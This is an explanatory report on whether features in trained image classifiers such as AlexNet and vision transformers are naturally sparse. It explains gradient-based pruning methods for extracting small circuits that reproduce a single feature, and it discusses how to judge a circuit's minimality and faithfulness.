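# Natural sparsity of features in trained image classifiers, and what it shows about modular structure

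## Features, computation graphs and the meanings of "sparse"

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each category it can assign. Researchers usually train and test such networks on ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Between the pixels and the scores, the network computes thousands of intermediate quantities, called features. One may be high wherever the picture contains a curved edge, another wherever it contains a dog's snout. The architecture allows each feature to depend on every connection that comes before it, but only experiments can show whether features do so after ordinary training.

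A feature is naturally sparse if it depends on only a small part of the network even though the training procedure was not designed to produce that result. If most features are like this, that would suggest, but not establish, that the network consists of modules, meaning parts that do separate jobs and that a researcher could study one at a time. The central study of the subject is *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022). Its hypothesis was that a trained network contains, for a given feature, a sparse path of computations that nearly reproduces it.

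### How the networks compute

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a set of two-dimensional grids of numbers, called channels; for a colour photograph the first layer receives three, for red, green and blue. A filter turns all the incoming channels into one new channel. It contains one kernel for each incoming channel, and a kernel is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network slides each kernel across its channel, multiplying and adding at every position, then sums the resulting maps and adds a constant b, the filter's bias:

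A_out = Σ_in (w_out,in ∗ A_in) + b_out

Here A_in is an incoming channel, w_out,in is the kernel that links it to the new channel, and ∗ is the sliding multiplication. A layer with 64 incoming channels and 192 filters therefore has 64 × 192 = 12,288 kernels. After the sum, the network usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this between them, successive layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

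Vision transformers work differently. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and represents each patch by a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It then passes the tokens through 12 blocks. In each block, attention heads mix information between tokens: a head gives every token a weighted average of material from the others, with weights that depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token x separately:

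MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i · x) v_i

Each of the MLP's 3,072 hidden units takes the dot product of the token with its own input weights k_i, applies an activation function σ, and adds its output vector v_i, scaled by the result, to the MLP's output. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the token's vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream, and it lets a late component directly use the output of a much earlier one.

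### What a feature is, and what feeds into it

Hamblin and colleagues define a feature in a way that covers both kinds of network:

f(x) = F_l(x) · f̂

F_l(x) is the vector of activations that the first l layers produce for the image x, and f̂ is a direction in the space of such vectors, given by one coefficient per channel. If f̂ is 1 for one channel and 0 for the others, the feature is the output of one filter. In a convolutional network, the feature is calculated at every position, so it is a map rather than a single number. Most of the experiments on natural sparsity use single filters, which are easy to list and sample.

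The more general definition is needed because single filters are not always the right unit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay in the online journal Distill, treats features as directions partly because some filters respond to several unrelated things. One popular tool for finding useful directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) used one on the vision transformer DINOv2, with a penalty on non-zero values in the training objective. Because such tools are designed to produce sparse features, the sparsity of their output is not evidence of natural sparsity. The same is true of the transcoders (stand-ins for MLPs, built from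 a much longer list of features) in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026). About 95% of their features are inactive on a typical image, but a fixed rule lets only 1,024 of the 49,152 features in a layer be active at once.

A network's computation graph is the network drawn as units joined by weighted connections. In a convolutional network, the natural connection to draw is the kernel, since it links one incoming channel to one outgoing channel. A single feature's graph is everything that feeds into it. For a filter in the third layer, this includes its own kernels and all the kernels of the first and second layers, but not the other filters in the third layer or anything later. A toy network with three colour channels and three layers of ten filters each has 30 + 100 + 100 = 230 kernels, and the graph of one third-layer filter contains 30 + 100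 + 10 = 140 of them. Real networks have much larger graphs. Hamblin and colleagues counted 12,864 kernels feeding into one third-layer filter of AlexNet, an early and fairly small ImageNet network.

### The car detector

The idea that a feature might need only a few of these connections came from people reading weights by eye. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, at length and found a filter in one of its middle-to-late layers that responds to cars. Its kernels make sense once one knows what the incoming channels respond to. Windows excite the filter when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom. A third kernel links the filter to a channel that responds to car bodies. Together, the three kernels form a simple, readable description of a car. Olah and colleagues called such a piece of the computation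 graph a circuit. This report also requires a circuit to approximately reproduce the chosen feature or decision.

The picture shows only three of the car filter's several hundred incoming kernels. Even those three are slightly idealised, because InceptionV1 often computes a connection in two steps with a ReLU in between, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU. For another family of features, the curve detectors, they mention a "long tail of smaller connections" and say that they do not understand the role of many of the small weights. But they also tested their understanding of the curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and got filters that behaved much like the originals. Without some such check, a drawing of the three kernels that are easiest to interpret does not establish that the other several hundred have no effect.

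Hamblin and colleagues point out that explaining a car by its wheels and windows only moves the question back one layer, because wheels and windows are themselves features computed from earlier features. A full account would have to go back to the pixels, and the graph grows very quickly. They proposed extracting the circuit automatically and measuring how much of the feature the circuit preserves. For the AlexNet filter with 12,864 kernels behind it, they ended with a diagram of 13 kernels.

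### Four meanings of "sparse"

People call networks sparse for at least four reasons, and a network can be sparse for one of them and dense for the others.

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one image. It depends on both the network and the image, and the active units may be completely different on the next image.

Weight sparsity means that many of the weights are zero or close to it. One can check this by counting the weights near zero, without using any images or choosing a feature to study.

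Sometimes whole filters are dead, with weights so small or so placed that the filter contributes nothing on any image. The network is then effectively narrower than its design, for every feature at once. (Dead filters, and the training settings that cause them, turn out to matter a good deal when one asks whether sparsity is natural.)

This report is about the remaining meaning of "sparse", that a given feature needs only a few connections. The number needed is meaningful only for a named feature, and it also depends on which images are tested and how close a match is required. The natural measure is the kept fraction, the share of eligible connections that a circuit retains while still reproducing the feature well enough. A lower kept fraction means a sparser feature. The term avoids confusion, because papers use "sparsity" in opposite ways. In Hamblin and colleagues' usage, a circuit at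 0.1 sparsity keeps 10% of the kernels, while other authors use the word for the share removed.

A small example shows how the meanings separate. Suppose a layer computes four outputs from four inputs with these weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output B | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Output C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

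Let the inputs vary independently around zero, each with a variance of 1. The layer is then dense by several measures. None of its sixteen weights is zero, no input or output is dead, and each output is positive about half the time, so a ReLU would leave about half of them active, as one would expect of a random network. But for practical purposes output A needs only two of its four connections. Its variance is 2² + 2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 8.08, and inputs 1 and 2 supply 8 of that, or 99%. Deleting the two small weights gives an output that correlates with the old one at 0.995. The same holds for B, C and D, each with a different pair of inputs.

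The matrix in this example could be called weight-sparse, since 0.2 is close to zero next to 2. But if every weight is 1 and inputs 3 and 4 vary only a tenth as much as inputs 1 and 2, then inputs 1 and 2 again supply 99% of the variance. This can't be seen from the weights, only by running data through the layer.

The example also shows why the long tail of weak connections behind the car detector can matter collectively, even if each connection is unimportant. If output A instead has two weights of 2 and two hundred weights of 0.2, each small weight is as negligible as before, but together they supply half the variance. A circuit that keeps only the two large weights then correlates with the original at about 0.71.

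In real networks, the connections a feature depends on are not always those with the largest weights, because a kernel can be large when some other feature depends on it. Hamblin and colleagues compared circuits chosen by weight size with circuits chosen by gradient-based scores, which estimate how much each kernel affects a particular feature. The gradient-based circuits preserved the features better in every network they tried, including one trained to favour small weights.

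### Few active units

Much of the evidence for sparsity in trained networks concerns activations. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of activation sparsity in ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, back more than a decade. For transformers, the standard reference is *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* by Li, You and colleagues (2022). They trained ViT-B/16 with ReLU in place of its usual activation function, GELU, which rarely gives an exact zero. The swap lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and let them measure sparsity by counting the non-zero units. On average, 6.3% of the hidden MLP units were active for a given token, or a little under 200 out of 3,072. At random initialisation around 50% are active, so the sparsity came from training, even though no term in the objective rewarded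 it.

Later measurements agree. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, report that 8.7% of hidden units were active on test images in an ordinarily trained ViT-B, and 5.7% in Swin-B, a related design. In a larger ViT-L trained on photographs of places, 3.9% were active. They connect these low figures to flat minima, solutions at which small changes to the weights barely change the training loss, and derive an equation that links flatness to the share of active units. No one has yet explained why the quantities in the equation change as they do during training.

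So activation sparsity is natural, in the sense that matters here, and large, but it is much less clear that it has anything to do with what the network has learned about images. Li and colleagues also trained the network on ImageNet pictures with entirely random labels, and every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active. The same happened when they replaced the pictures with random pixels. Random labels give the network no wheels-and-windows structure to find in the task, yet about as few of its units are active as in a classifier trained on real labels.

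*A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, by Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues, describes another kind of sparse activity, in which a few entries of an activation vector are far larger than all the others. They examined the vector at each image location in three transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Because the vectors contained no exact zeros to count, they measured sparsity by kurtosis, which captures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. From some intermediate layer onwards, a subset of locations had very sparse vectors, mostly in backgrounds and patches of uniform texture. These vectors were nearly the same across locations and images. In a transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, the sparsest vectors from 500 different images had an average correlation of 0.996 with one another. Robinson and colleagues called the pattern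 a null code because they think it marks locations with no useful information. They also suggested that it in effect masks those locations, since transformers rescale each token's vector before every attention or MLP step, and a few very large entries then shrink all the others.

"Null" is probably too strong, because the tokens are not empty. Robinson and colleagues connect the code to the tokens with unusually large vectors that other groups had found in image backgrounds. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple linear classifier trained on one such token from DINOv2 reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. The background token had lost information about its own patch and carried information about the whole image. In a CLIP-type model, they found that fewer than ten MLP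 units seem to drive the large vectors, and silencing the units responsible reduced classification performance by about 20%. Varma and colleagues found that deleting the five most active autoencoder features from the large background tokens of DINOv2 changed the model's final representation by only 0.31%. I would not read this as contradicting the 20% drop, because removing five features from a token is much milder than preventing the token from forming, and the models were different.

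These findings have limited implications for the graph of a single feature. If a unit's output is exactly zero on a given image, its outgoing connections contribute nothing to any later feature on that image. Its incoming connections may still matter, because the output is zero as a result of a sum over all the unit's inputs, and deleting some of those inputs could switch the unit on.

Even the reduction in outgoing connections mostly disappears across many images, because different units are active each time. If each token activated a random 6.3% of the units, more than 99% of the units would have been active at least once after 100 tokens, which is about half of one image. Real activity is not random in this way, but Li and colleagues checked whether a language model, T5, used only a small group of units and left the rest inactive. In the layer they plotted, every unit was active at least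 sometimes, and 99% were active on more than 1% of inputs. A feature that has to respond correctly to thousands of images could depend on nearly all the units.

The null code is, if anything, less relevant to the question, because it describes the shape of an activation vector, and a vector with a few huge entries can both come from and feed into dense connections. Robinson and colleagues compared the code with the weights around it and found that most components had a mixture of positive and negative responses to it, which they interpreted as a distributed interaction. The main exception was in the CLIP-trained transformer, where a small group of MLP units seemed to contribute disproportionately to producing the code. That fits with the handful of units that Jiang and colleagues found, and it is the closest thing in this literature to a sparse circuit. But as with the car detector, only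 the last few units before the feature have been identified, and it is still unknown how much of the network those units need.

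## Extracting the circuit that computes one feature

To trace a feature back to the pixels automatically, Hamblin and colleagues adapted network pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster while keeping its accuracy. Pruning methods usually try to keep the loss, the error that training minimises, from rising. They instead pruned to preserve the response of one chosen feature, without trying to preserve the rest of the network.

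### The pruning problem

Let θ stand for the network's parameters and f(θ; x) for the feature's response to an image x. A circuit is a second set of parameters, θ̄, made from the first by setting some entries to zero. The best circuit of a given size κ is the one that minimises the summed change in the feature's responses to a set of images x_i:

Δf(θ̄) = Σ_i | f(θ; x_i) − f(θ̄; x_i) |

with at most κ non-zero entries in θ̄, and every entry θ̄_j equal to either θ_j or 0.

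The last condition rules out retraining. Engineers often train a pruned network a little more so that the surviving weights can make up for the lost ones. But a small circuit obtained that way would show only that a small circuit can learn the feature. Natural sparsity is a claim about the circuits already in the trained network, and keeping the weights frozen ensures that any circuit that preserves the feature was one of them.

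Hamblin and colleagues pruned whole kernels, so κ is a number of kernels. Engineers more often delete entire filters because that saves more computing time, but it also removes all of a filter's incoming connections, whether or not the feature needs them. Pruning single weights would break up the small spatial patterns that make a kernel readable. A circuit with few kernels is also simple to diagram.

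Only kernels in the feature's own graph are eligible, because counting the others would make every early-layer feature look sparse. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, the five convolutional layers in the version of AlexNet that Hamblin and colleagues used have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 output channels, for a total of 250,048 kernels. A third-layer filter can receive signals through 3 × 64 kernels in the first layer, 64 × 192 in the second and 192 of its own, a total of 12,672. That is 5% of the network's kernels, so a circuit that kept every connection the filter could use would still look 95% smaller than the network.

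The eligible set grows quickly with depth, and the same kept fraction therefore means very different numbers of kernels:

| Layer of the AlexNet filter | Eligible kernels | Kernels in a 0.1% circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 12,672 | 13 |
| Fourth | 86,592 | 87 |
| Fifth | 184,768 | 185 |

The figure for the third layer is 192 lower than the 12,864 that Hamblin and colleagues report. There are 192 first-layer kernels and the filter itself also has 192, so they may have counted one of those groups twice. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

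Vision transformers have no kernels, so extracting a circuit from one requires another kind of edge. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) draws the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. Much as in a convolutional network, the aim is to select a set of edges that is sufficient for a task such as recognising a class. The main difference is that Hamblin and colleagues set kernels outside the circuit to zero, while this method uses activation patching on the rest of the graph, replacing activity from the original image with activity from a corrupted one, here an image without the object.

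### Why ranking replaces searching

Testing every possible circuit is infeasible. There are about 3.5 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,672, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need around 10²⁷ years.

A better search algorithm probably wouldn't make the exact problem tractable either. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied a closely related problem in multi-layer perceptrons. Given a network, one input and a size limit, the task is to find a set of units within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that this is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow. Accepting a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much, because an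 efficient method that guaranteed a result within a fixed number of units of the smallest would contradict standard assumptions in complexity theory.

These are worst-case results for fully connected networks, where a circuit is a set of units rather than kernels. Extracting a circuit from a trained image classifier could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

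Hamblin and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem. They gave each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much the feature would change if that kernel alone were removed, and kept the κ kernels with the highest scores. This only requires sorting 12,672 scores once they are computed, which takes a computer almost no time.

The estimate comes from a gradient. Suppose a is some activation inside the network, and one wants to know what happens to the feature f when a becomes zero. The first-order Taylor approximation extends the feature's current slope in a straight line:

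f(a = 0) ≈ f(a) − a · ∂f/∂a

Removing an activation a changes the feature f by roughly |a · ∂f/∂a|, which is used as the activation's score. A large activation gets a low score if the feature is insensitive to it, and a tiny activation gets a low score even if the feature is very sensitive to it. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the kernels for an image, whereas measuring their true effects would take a separate run for each kernel.

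The first score, ActGrad, applies this formula to the map that a kernel produces before the filter adds the maps together. If the map has height H and width W, and a_hw is its value at one position, the score is

ActGrad(k) = (1 / HW) Σ_hw | a_hw · ∂f/∂a_hw |

SNIP applies the same idea to the kernel's weights. Its name is short for single-shot network pruning, and its designers meant it for networks that had not been trained yet. For a kernel of n weights w_i, where n is 9 if the kernel is three by three,

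SNIP(k) = (1 / n) Σ_i | w_i · ∂f/∂w_i |

As a baseline, Hamblin and colleagues also ranked kernels by average weight size, which involves neither the images nor the feature:

Magnitude(k) = (1 / n) Σ_i | w_i |

ActGrad and SNIP are closely related. A kernel's map is linear in the kernel's weights, so without the absolute values, the sum of w · ∂f/∂w over the weights equals the sum of a · ∂f/∂a over the positions. The scores differ only in which terms can cancel. The network reuses each weight at every position, so SNIP adds up a weight's effects at all positions before taking the absolute value. A kernel that raises the feature in some places and lowers it in others can therefore get a low SNIP score and a high ActGrad score. Otherwise, the two rankings should be similar.

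Some older pruning methods also use second derivatives. Their designers reasoned that training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero, which makes a first-order estimate of little use. But training does not push the gradient of an individual feature towards zero, and Hamblin and colleagues left out the second derivatives.

### A case with four connections

A feature that responds to dogs' snouts might receive signals from two channels, one for fur and one for wheels, each with a single input. If both inputs equal 1 on some image, the fur channel is 1 × 1 = 1, the wheel channel is 5 × 1 = 5, and the snout feature is 2 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 2.05.

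| Connection | Weight | Signal it passes on (a) | Feature's sensitivity to that signal (∂f/∂a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 → fur | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 2 → wheel | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fur → snout | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wheel → snout | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

With a single image and a single position, ActGrad and SNIP give the same scores. When limited to two connections, both methods keep the two that run through the fur channel, and the circuit outputs 2, compared with 2.05 for the full network.

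Ranking by weight size keeps the weights of 5 and 2, which belong to different paths, so the resulting circuit outputs zero on every image. The weight of 5 has almost nothing to do with snouts, but the classifier may depend on the wheel channel to recognise trucks, and someone pruning to preserve overall accuracy would be right to keep that weight.

The example also shows a weakness of the gradient scores. They add up to 4.1, twice the response they are supposed to account for, because the two fur connections lie on one path and each one's score counts the whole signal. Each scores 2 in the intact network, but removing both lowers the response by only 2, because once one is gone the other has no effect.

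ReLUs cause a different error. Suppose a channel receives +1 through one connection and −3 through another. The sum is −2, so the ReLU outputs zero. A small change to either input doesn't change that output, so the gradient is zero and both connections score zero. Yet deleting the inhibitory connection would raise the output to 1. Averaging over many images reduces this error, since the channel will usually be active on some of them, but doesn't remove it.

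The third gradient method, FORCE, tries to deal with the first of these weaknesses. It removes kernels in rounds and recalculates the SNIP scores after each round, using only what remains of the network. If m kernels are eligible, the number left after round t out of T is

k_t = m^(1 − t/T) · κ^(t/T)

which removes the same proportion every time. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds. Going from 12,672 kernels to 13 then means roughly halving the circuit at each step, to 6,367, then 3,200, then 1,608 and so on. In the toy network, a cut to either fur connection would bring the other's score down to zero at the next round.

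Repeated scoring takes much longer. Also, after the first round, the scores measure each kernel's effect on an already altered feature. If the early cuts distort the feature, later rounds will preserve the distorted version.

### The comparison on four networks

Hamblin and colleagues tested the methods on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet; VGG11, a plain stack of layers with small filters; Inception, whose layers run filters of several sizes side by side; and ResNet18, whose blocks add their input to their output. They took 60 filters from each network, all from the third convolutional layer onwards. They calculated the scores on 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class, and extracted circuits at 13 sizes, from 99% of the eligible kernels down to 0.1%.

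A circuit's score is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between its responses to the images and those of the original filter. The score is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. This test is lenient because a circuit that responds at half the proper strength can still score 1.

The gradient-based methods all beat the ranking by weight size and performed about equally well. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only AlexNet, describes their differences in more detail. ActGrad generally did best on the ordinary network, though FORCE was slightly ahead among the very smallest circuits, by about 0.08 in correlation. That is a small improvement for ten rounds of scoring, and Hamblin and colleagues used ActGrad when they went on to prune every filter in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers.

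The three gradient scores nearly tie, so the amount of sparsity the method finds doesn't seem to depend on which one it uses. This is weaker evidence than three independent methods would provide, because FORCE is SNIP repeated and SNIP is ActGrad with a different pattern of cancellation. All three could therefore miss the same important kernels.

The results for the smallest circuits also need some care, because ranking kernels one by one doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked kernels connect. If no unbroken path leads from the pixels to the feature, the circuit cannot respond to the image, and Hamblin and colleagues recorded its correlation as zero. In a version of AlexNet that they had trained to favour small weights, 6% of the ActGrad circuits had no complete path when 1% of the kernels were kept. The share was 30% with 0.5% kept and 81% with 0.1% kept. A zero of this kind is weak evidence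 about the feature itself, because a method that required complete paths might have found a working circuit of the same size.

Even a connected circuit may contain dead ends, which are kernels whose output leads nowhere or whose filter receives no input. Deleting them makes the circuit smaller without changing what it computes, so the nominal fraction of kernels kept can overstate the true one. A filter that has lost all its kernels still outputs its constant bias, which can affect later layers even though a diagram shows no connection from that filter. Hamblin and colleagues also removed these biases for their diagrams. They found that this mattered only in circuits with less than 10% of the kernels, where the effect was usually small, and that in a few cases it increased the correlation.

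Another choice is whether to adjust for differences in scores between layers. Scores in one layer can run systematically higher than in another, either because that layer matters more or because gradients grow or shrink as they pass through the network. Hamblin and colleagues tried rescaling the scores within each layer to a common range before ranking. In circuits that kept 10% of the kernels of the small-weight AlexNet, the original circuits retained almost all of the first layer's kernels, while the rescaled ones retained between 35% and 60%. Rescaling preserved the features better in some cases and worse in others. So two circuits of the same size can contain quite different kernels and do about equally well, which is a reason to trust the size of an extracted circuit more than its exact list of kernels.

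### AlexNet's conv3:56

Hamblin and colleagues reduced conv3:56, a third-layer AlexNet filter, to a circuit of 13 kernels. That is 0.10% of the eligible kernels, whichever total one uses, and corresponds to the smallest circuit size in their experiments.

The circuit has only thirteen kernels, which tightly limits its shape. Each second-layer channel that contributes to the response needs at least one kernel leading into it and one leading out, and the circuit also needs at least one first-layer kernel, so at most six of the 192 second-layer channels can contribute. By the same reasoning, at most six of the 64 first-layer channels can contribute. The filter has access to all 256 channels, but a handful of them are enough to produce something close to its usual response.

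Unlike the drawing of the car detector, the diagram shows the whole calculation back to the pixels. Each line's colour shows whether the kernel excites or inhibits, and its thickness shows the kernel's ActGrad score. First-layer filters appear as small colour pictures, since their three kernels apply to red, green and blue. For later filters, the diagram shows synthetic images that strongly excite them. Hamblin and colleagues generated these images from the circuit rather than the full network, so that they match the calculation shown. A viewer can follow how first-layer patterns combine into more complicated ones.

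Such a diagram is much more useful when it is small, and a reader can take in 13 kernels at a glance. In the earlier version of the paper, Hamblin and colleagues drew the same filter with 210 kernels, about 1.6% of the total. They admitted that the static picture was hard to read and built an interactive tool for isolating one filter at a time.

Conv3:56 was chosen as an illustration because it survives extreme pruning, so it is weak evidence about the typical filter. AlexNet's features vary widely in how much pruning they withstand, and many deteriorate with much less.

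### What a small circuit proves

The size of an extracted circuit is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces the feature as accurately on the same images. Even if a crude method found a circuit of 13 kernels, the smallest has 13 or fewer, and a better method might find a smaller one.

If keeping only 5% of a feature's kernels doesn't preserve it, the feature may depend on more than 5%, or the ranking may have picked the wrong kernels. Preserving a feature with few kernels is therefore much stronger evidence that it is sparse than failing to do so is that it is dense.

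A toy network shows how loose the upper bound can be. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six units. Unit 1 copies x₂. Units 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Units 4 and 5 both calculate x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and unit 6 calculates x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. The network combines all six by XOR. Everything except unit 1 cancels, and the output is simply x₂. Several circuits give this output on every possible input, and each is "minimal" in some sense:

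| Units kept | Kept fraction | Sense in which the circuit is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% | Removing at least one of the units breaks it |
| 1, 2, 3 | 50% | Removing any single unit breaks it |
| 2, 4 | 33% | Removing any unit or group of units breaks it |
| 1 | 17% | No working circuit is smaller |

Units 2 and 3 cancel each other, so removing both does no harm, although removing either one alone does. Testing units 1, 2 and 3 by removing them one at a time would therefore suggest that all three are essential. The last two circuits in the table have no units in common, yet both compute the network's output perfectly, so finding a small circuit doesn't establish that it is the only one.

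Keeping the highest-scoring kernels provides none of these guarantees, as the dead ends in Hamblin and colleagues' circuits show. One could instead delete kernels one at a time, checking the feature after each deletion, until every remaining kernel was essential on its own. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. For conv3:56, that could mean around 160 million checks, and the resulting circuit might still be no better than the 50% circuit in the table.

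Simple rankings also leave room for improvement in a larger network. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) scored whole channels of ResNet-101 and kept the top fraction, a common method for which they cite Hamblin and colleagues among others. They were extracting the circuit for the decision about a class, not for a single feature. They then ran the same method on 1,000 random subsets of the class's images, leaving out each image with a probability of 60%, and kept only the channels that it selected consistently. On ImageNet, the ordinary circuits reached their best average accuracy, 83%, with 70% of the channels, while the circuits of consistent channels reached 95% with 34%.

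That accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. The full network scored only 78%, so the smaller circuits weren't reproducing its behaviour. They were also tested only on images of the class they were extracted for, so a circuit could pass by always giving the same answer. But both kinds of circuit were tested the same way, and a simple change in how Anani and colleagues selected channels gave a better score at about half the size, so the 70% was clearly not the minimum.

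To prove that a circuit cannot be smaller, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a member of each blocking set is therefore a lower bound on circuit size. In experiments on small image classifiers, circuits found by deleting one component at a time sometimes matched this bound, which means that no smaller circuit existed.

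So simple methods sometimes find the optimum, but the argument relies on a test that a working circuit never fails after gaining components. Correlation with the original feature isn't such a test. Hadad and colleagues also used software that checks a network's behaviour over continuous ranges of inputs, and it can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. For conv3:56, the architecture guarantees only that a working circuit needs at least three kernels, one in each layer. The smallest circuit that reproduces the filter as well as Hamblin and colleagues' did has between three and 13 kernels.

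## How far an extracted circuit can be trusted

A small circuit is evidence of sparsity only if it does what the full network does. How closely it matches the network is called its faithfulness. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and the same circuit can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

### Measuring the match

Errors of scale don't affect the correlation score that Hamblin and colleagues used, but they do affect the absolute error in their pruning problem. Suppose a feature's responses to five images are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(f − 2) from them:

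| Source of the signal | Responses | Absolute correlation | Average absolute error | Next unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| Circuit giving half the feature | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Circuit giving its negative | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Circuit that mixes up two images | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |

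The half-strength circuit never activates the next unit. Even the negative of the feature gets a perfect score. One circuit has a lower correlation than the others, and it is the only one that leaves the next layer's output intact.

Hamblin and colleagues defend using correlation by saying that the original responses can be "trivially recovered" from the circuit's. That is true, since if the circuit's responses are half the originals, one only has to multiply by two. Correlation is a reasonable test of whether a few kernels determine when the feature is high or low. But the later layers of the network don't make this correction, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the circuit could replace the feature. Absolute error is stricter, but it depends on the feature's scale. An error of 1 matters much less for a feature that reaches 100 than for one that never exceeds 2.

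For a class circuit, the target is a decision, and the usual measure is accuracy. *Seeing Through Circuits*, by Żukowska and colleagues, counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most a chosen amount below the full model's, but sets no limit on how far above it can be. The circuits of consistently selected channels from Anani and colleagues beat the full network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and by a much larger margin on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers. There, the full network was right 7% of the time and the best circuits 94%. In the same experiments, accuracy rose with circuit size up to a point, then fell as more channels were restored. Anani and colleagues see the fall as damage from irrelevant channels, but a circuit with every channel is the network itself, so it is perfectly faithful despite its lower accuracy.

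Comparing the circuit's decisions with the network's, and not with the correct labels, avoids this problem. But simple agreement can be high by chance. If the network assigns a class to only 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never assigns it agrees with the network 90% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of decisions were independent but kept their own rates of "yes". For the circuit that never assigns the class, both are 0.9, so κ is 0. If the network and the circuit each assign the class to 50 of the 100 images and agree on 90, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.8.

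Correcting for chance agreement can change a conclusion. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared class circuits in DeiT-III, a vision transformer, with those in copies that had 70% or 90% of their weights pruned and were then trained further. The circuits consisted of nodes, which are activations at eight places in each block, 74,160 in all. At equal κ, which corrects for chance agreement, the circuits of one 90%-pruned copy were 0.8 percentage points larger than the original's. At equal raw agreement, they were 0.5 points smaller, although that difference was within the margin of error. The heavily pruned copy rarely predicts the class, so its decisions are easy to match by chance.

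### What stands in for the missing parts

Testing a circuit requires replacing the activations of everything outside it, most simply with zeros. Zero ablation can make a circuit look too large, because the circuit then has to include parts that only supply a constant. Suppose a feature computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a varies between 0 and 3 and b stays within 0.1 of 5. Setting b to zero makes the feature zero on every image, so the circuit has to include b even though b carries almost no information about the image. Replacing b with its average instead gives nearly the right answer from a alone.

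Deleting thousands of kernels also deletes their average contributions, which probably affects some of Hamblin and colleagues' results. A constant shift in the feature itself doesn't change the correlation, but a shift in an earlier layer goes through a ReLU first and can turn a channel off. Some features may therefore deteriorate quickly under pruning more because they lose these averages than because they lose information.

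Mean ablation can distort a circuit's apparent size when a unit never takes its average value. Suppose b is 10 on the half of the images that contain wheels and 0 on the rest. Mean ablation sets it to 5 on every image. A later feature that depends on wheels still gets some of that evidence from the ablated unit, so its circuit can look too small. A feature that wheels inhibit may need extra components to cancel the constant inhibition, so its circuit can look too large.

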